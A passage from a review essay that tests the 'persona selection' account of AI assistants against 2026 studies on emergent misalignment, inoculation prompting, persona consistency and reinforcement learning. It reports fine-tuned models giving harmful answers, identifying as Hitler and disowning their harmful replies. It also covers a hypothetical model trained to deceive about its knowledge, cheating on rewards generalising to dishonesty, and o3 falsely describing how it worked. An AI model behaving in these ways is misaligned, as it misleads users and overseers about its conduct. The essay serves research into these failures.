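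In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this misalignment by splitting the internal activity of four open models into separate features. They found features that became stronger after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening one of them in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, they found stories about villains and domination.

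Yet fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on requests and replies that a language model had written from the same material did. Persona selection can explain the difference, because a villainous reply in the Assistant's turn is evidence about the Assistant's character in a way that a story about a villain isn't. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the reply format or the model-written wording was responsible. Either way, the models that learned to predict villains from the documents could play one without doing so by default.

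### Does the new character hold together?

An honest but malicious person would admit to being malicious. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether models would do the same. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one.

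Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned AI in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the well-behaved AI, but they also gave harmful replies. The worst of their ten replies to each question was harmful for 65 to 97 per cent of questions.

Persona selection could be defended on the grounds that a malicious character would lie about itself. When asked to identify its own replies, the insecure-code model also chose its harmful ones over an alternative only 14 per cent of the time, but a lying character might do the same. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that training can strengthen harmful behaviour without much changing how the model describes itself. Persona selection allows for changes to separate traits, but they point out that it doesn't predict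 how well those traits will fit together.

Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to represent characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose an endpoint of the scale 19 per cent of the time before training, 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Fine-tuning on code, whether secure or insecure, therefore caused part of the change. If training only updated the model's estimate of who the Assistant is, its portrayals of other people should have stayed the same.

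### Habits that are evidence of nothing

The bees and crows in *Story Imprinting* are harder to explain with this theory. The stories were about other people, and an ordinary helpful assistant would write a story when a user asked for one. Under the rule that Marks and colleagues propose, training on these stories shouldn't have changed how the Assistant responds to "don't do that". Post-training also can't have picked an existing character who reacts by talking about bees, because no familiar kind of person does that.

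The strict version of persona selection changes only the probability of each role in the role-inference formula. But the stories seem to have changed what the model expects a speaker in a given role to write, by teaching it something new about what helpful people do.

Marks and colleagues wrote before these results appeared. A defender of their view could argue that the Assistant still depends on what the model knows about similar people, so new knowledge about those people should affect it. This argument keeps the general idea and strengthens the case that third-party text matters. But it also means that developers could no longer predict the effect of a training example just by asking who would have written the reply.

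*Story Imprinting* proposes that habits carry over through similar internal states. If so, an assistant could pick up arbitrary habits from conversations on the web, provided that people resembling it reacted consistently to a situation. The proposal would be weakened if someone measured those states and found that their similarity didn't predict which habits carried over.

Inoculation prompting provides a partial test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training would otherwise have led them to identify as Hitler. During training, they were prompted to give the response that "a well-known 20th-century person might have given". The finished models identified as Hitler 90 per cent of the time with that prompt and never without it. Persona selection can explain this, since the models were following an instruction.

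Another group of inoculated models gave more misaligned answers when told "Adopt a HHH LLM character" (helpful, honest and harmless), which hardly seems like a request for bad behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparing the text alone. The result favours an explanation based on similar internal states over one based on the model reasoning about its character, at least for behaviour learned under a particular prompt.

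### A neutral engine or a hidden agent?

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the model might influence what it does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On this view, all goals come from characters, and the text from which the model learned those characters continues to influence it.

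The view at the other end is that the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and may have goals unlike anyone's. Human text would then explain how the Assistant behaves, but it would be little help in predicting what the model would do if it stopped playing the Assistant.

A possibility between these two views is that post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as someone who knows about them and lies, or switch to someone whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system deceives the user even though the character it writes as isn't lying.

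The model might also be following plots it learned from fiction, as well as imitating characters. Marks and colleagues mention *Breaking Bad*, the television series in which a mild chemistry teacher becomes a drug lord. A model that had learned such plots might predict that a helpful Assistant will eventually go bad, even if nothing in the Assistant's character suggested it.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant is a character learned from human text or something new. They expect training to reuse characters that the model already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. Most post-training also rewards behaviour that a helpful person could plausibly show. But reinforcement learning can teach a network to play chess and Go without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from text.

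The experiments don't settle whether the assistant is a character learned from human text or something new. The biased coin flip is evidence against a purely neutral predictor, but the bias could come from a hidden agent, from the Assistant's preferences affecting the prediction, or from a plot in which things go the Assistant's way. Researchers have found that post-trained models mostly reuse internal features from pretraining, and in one study under 1 per cent of features were new. But reused features may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

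Behaviour that no person would show seems to count against persona selection. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues reply that an author can try to write a sensible character and fail, through lack of skill or because the notes on the character contradict each other. That is a fair answer for slips in arithmetic, but it could be used to explain away almost any odd behaviour. Odd behaviour that consistently served some goal would be a stronger objection, because incompetence wouldn't explain the consistency.

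### A standard for other characters

If the Assistant is one character among many, a model playing a pirate should have no particular reason to draw on the Assistant. G. (2026) tested this in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries, either as one of these characters or as the default Assistant, and answered whether it had written them.

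When playing the Assistant, the model put the probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 0.89, about the same as for its own, and the pirate's at 0.05. Characters generally recognised their own work, but the pirate also claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

A natural guess is that the pirate rejects a text if its real author would have found it more predictable. For the more distinctive characters, that comparison predicted very little. What worked better was

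advantage = H(text | Assistant) − H(text | character)

where H is the model's average uncertainty while it reads the text in each role. The pirate tends to claim a text that is more predictable to a pirate than to the Assistant, whoever wrote it. G. tried every other character in the Assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best standards of comparison out of 23.

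It was one of the worst for characters close to the Assistant, such as the professor. The Assistant's own judgements also had no such standard, and the base model didn't serve as one.

G. suggests that the model plays a character by starting from the Assistant and adding a difference, so the Assistant is always available for comparison. This is speculative, because the evidence consists of correlations in one model and researchers chose to define the characters' internal directions as differences from the Assistant.

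If the suggestion is right, human text no longer reaches each character separately after post-training, because the model builds its pirates and dragons on top of the Assistant. This doesn't make the Assistant itself new, however. A defender of persona selection can say that post-training gave one character far more practice than the rest, and that its summaries were still hard to tell from a librarian's. (A one-sentence news summary leaves little room for personality, so that resemblance may not mean much.)

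Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by post-training a model as a pirate for as long as models are post-trained as the Assistant. If the pirate then became the standard character, the Assistant's position would come from training and not from anything special about being an assistant.

### Finding out by acting

Another objection is that a model can learn what it is from the results of its own actions. The forum post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* develops this idea from a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind persona selection. Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the Assistant and doesn't merely play it. Lindsey asked whether a model that answers as John F. Kennedy also realizes Kennedy.

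According to the post, the role of AI assistant fits a model's circumstances better than the role of Kennedy does. A model that believed it was Kennedy would fail if it tried to sign a cheque or phone his wife, and it would find that it could write in most programming languages, which Kennedy couldn't. A model that believes it is an AI assistant expects users, code interpreters and memory files, and it does encounter them. The post proposes an experiment in which developers tell a model that it is Kennedy and then use reinforcement learning to train it on many programming tasks. Its author expects it would be hard to end up with a model that still believed it was a president in the 1960s.

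Developers still decide much of the character, and some traits are arbitrary, according to the post. No amount of experience could show a model that its name wasn't Claude. On this account, third-party conversation will therefore lose its influence unevenly. Assumptions borrowed from people, such as having hands, should fade where acting on them fails. Humour, tastes and ways of comforting someone could remain, because experience doesn't contradict them in the same way.

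OpenAI's o3 is hard to explain on this account because it claimed to have used its own MacBook even after extensive reinforcement learning, including on code. A defender could answer that the training rewarded correct solutions and didn't penalize false descriptions of how the model had reached them. If models kept making such claims after training in which the false belief made them fail, that would be strong evidence against the account.

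A commenter on the post objects that it conflates the language model with the character. A well-informed model could represent both that it is a program capable of writing as many people and that it is currently writing as Kennedy. A code interpreter would puzzle Kennedy but not necessarily the model. Experience would then improve the model's representation of itself without necessarily changing the character.

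Researchers find similar patterns inside models for the Assistant and for other characters, but the post also questions how much this shows. If a man called Joe Smith came to believe he was Jesus, his brain would presumably still represent the world in much the same way, and the difference might be hard to find. This is a reason not to treat the similarity as decisive, but it doesn't show that a difference exists.

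### Would more reinforcement learning weaken the influence?

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what an assistant would write. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so it can more easily produce behaviour that no person in the training data showed. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could make assistants less like characters, especially on tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories at once. But they saw no sign of this during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

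Asvin and Lindsey made the most direct measurement. They found that reinforcement learning modestly increased OLMo 3 32B's extra certainty about its own text, mostly outside the assistant's turn. They describe the wider change during post-training as a move from simulating a character to acting as one. But a model could make that move and still keep habits it learned from people, and they didn't test for such habits.

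Reinforcement learning can also strengthen characters the model learned from text. Vetter and colleagues cite work in which emergent misalignment arose from flawed rewards, without any harmful examples to copy. Persona selection explains this the same way it explains misalignment from training on insecure code, on the idea that someone who cheats on a test is more likely to be dishonest elsewhere.

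What the reward covers may therefore matter more than the amount of training. When Baines and colleagues rewarded choices compatible with two motives, documents about one of the motives had less effect than they did with supervised fine-tuning. When Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmlessness, the benefits of documents about good conduct survived. Months of training on programming probably do little to change how an assistant consoles someone, so it may still respond much as people on a forum would.

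Pretraining text is also changing. Marks and colleagues point out that each generation of models learns from text about earlier chatbots, which gives the next Assistant an AI character to draw on. Models could become less like the people in their training data even without more reinforcement learning. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to keep the pretraining text fixed, vary the amount of reinforcement learning, and test for a habit that only the human speakers in that text had.
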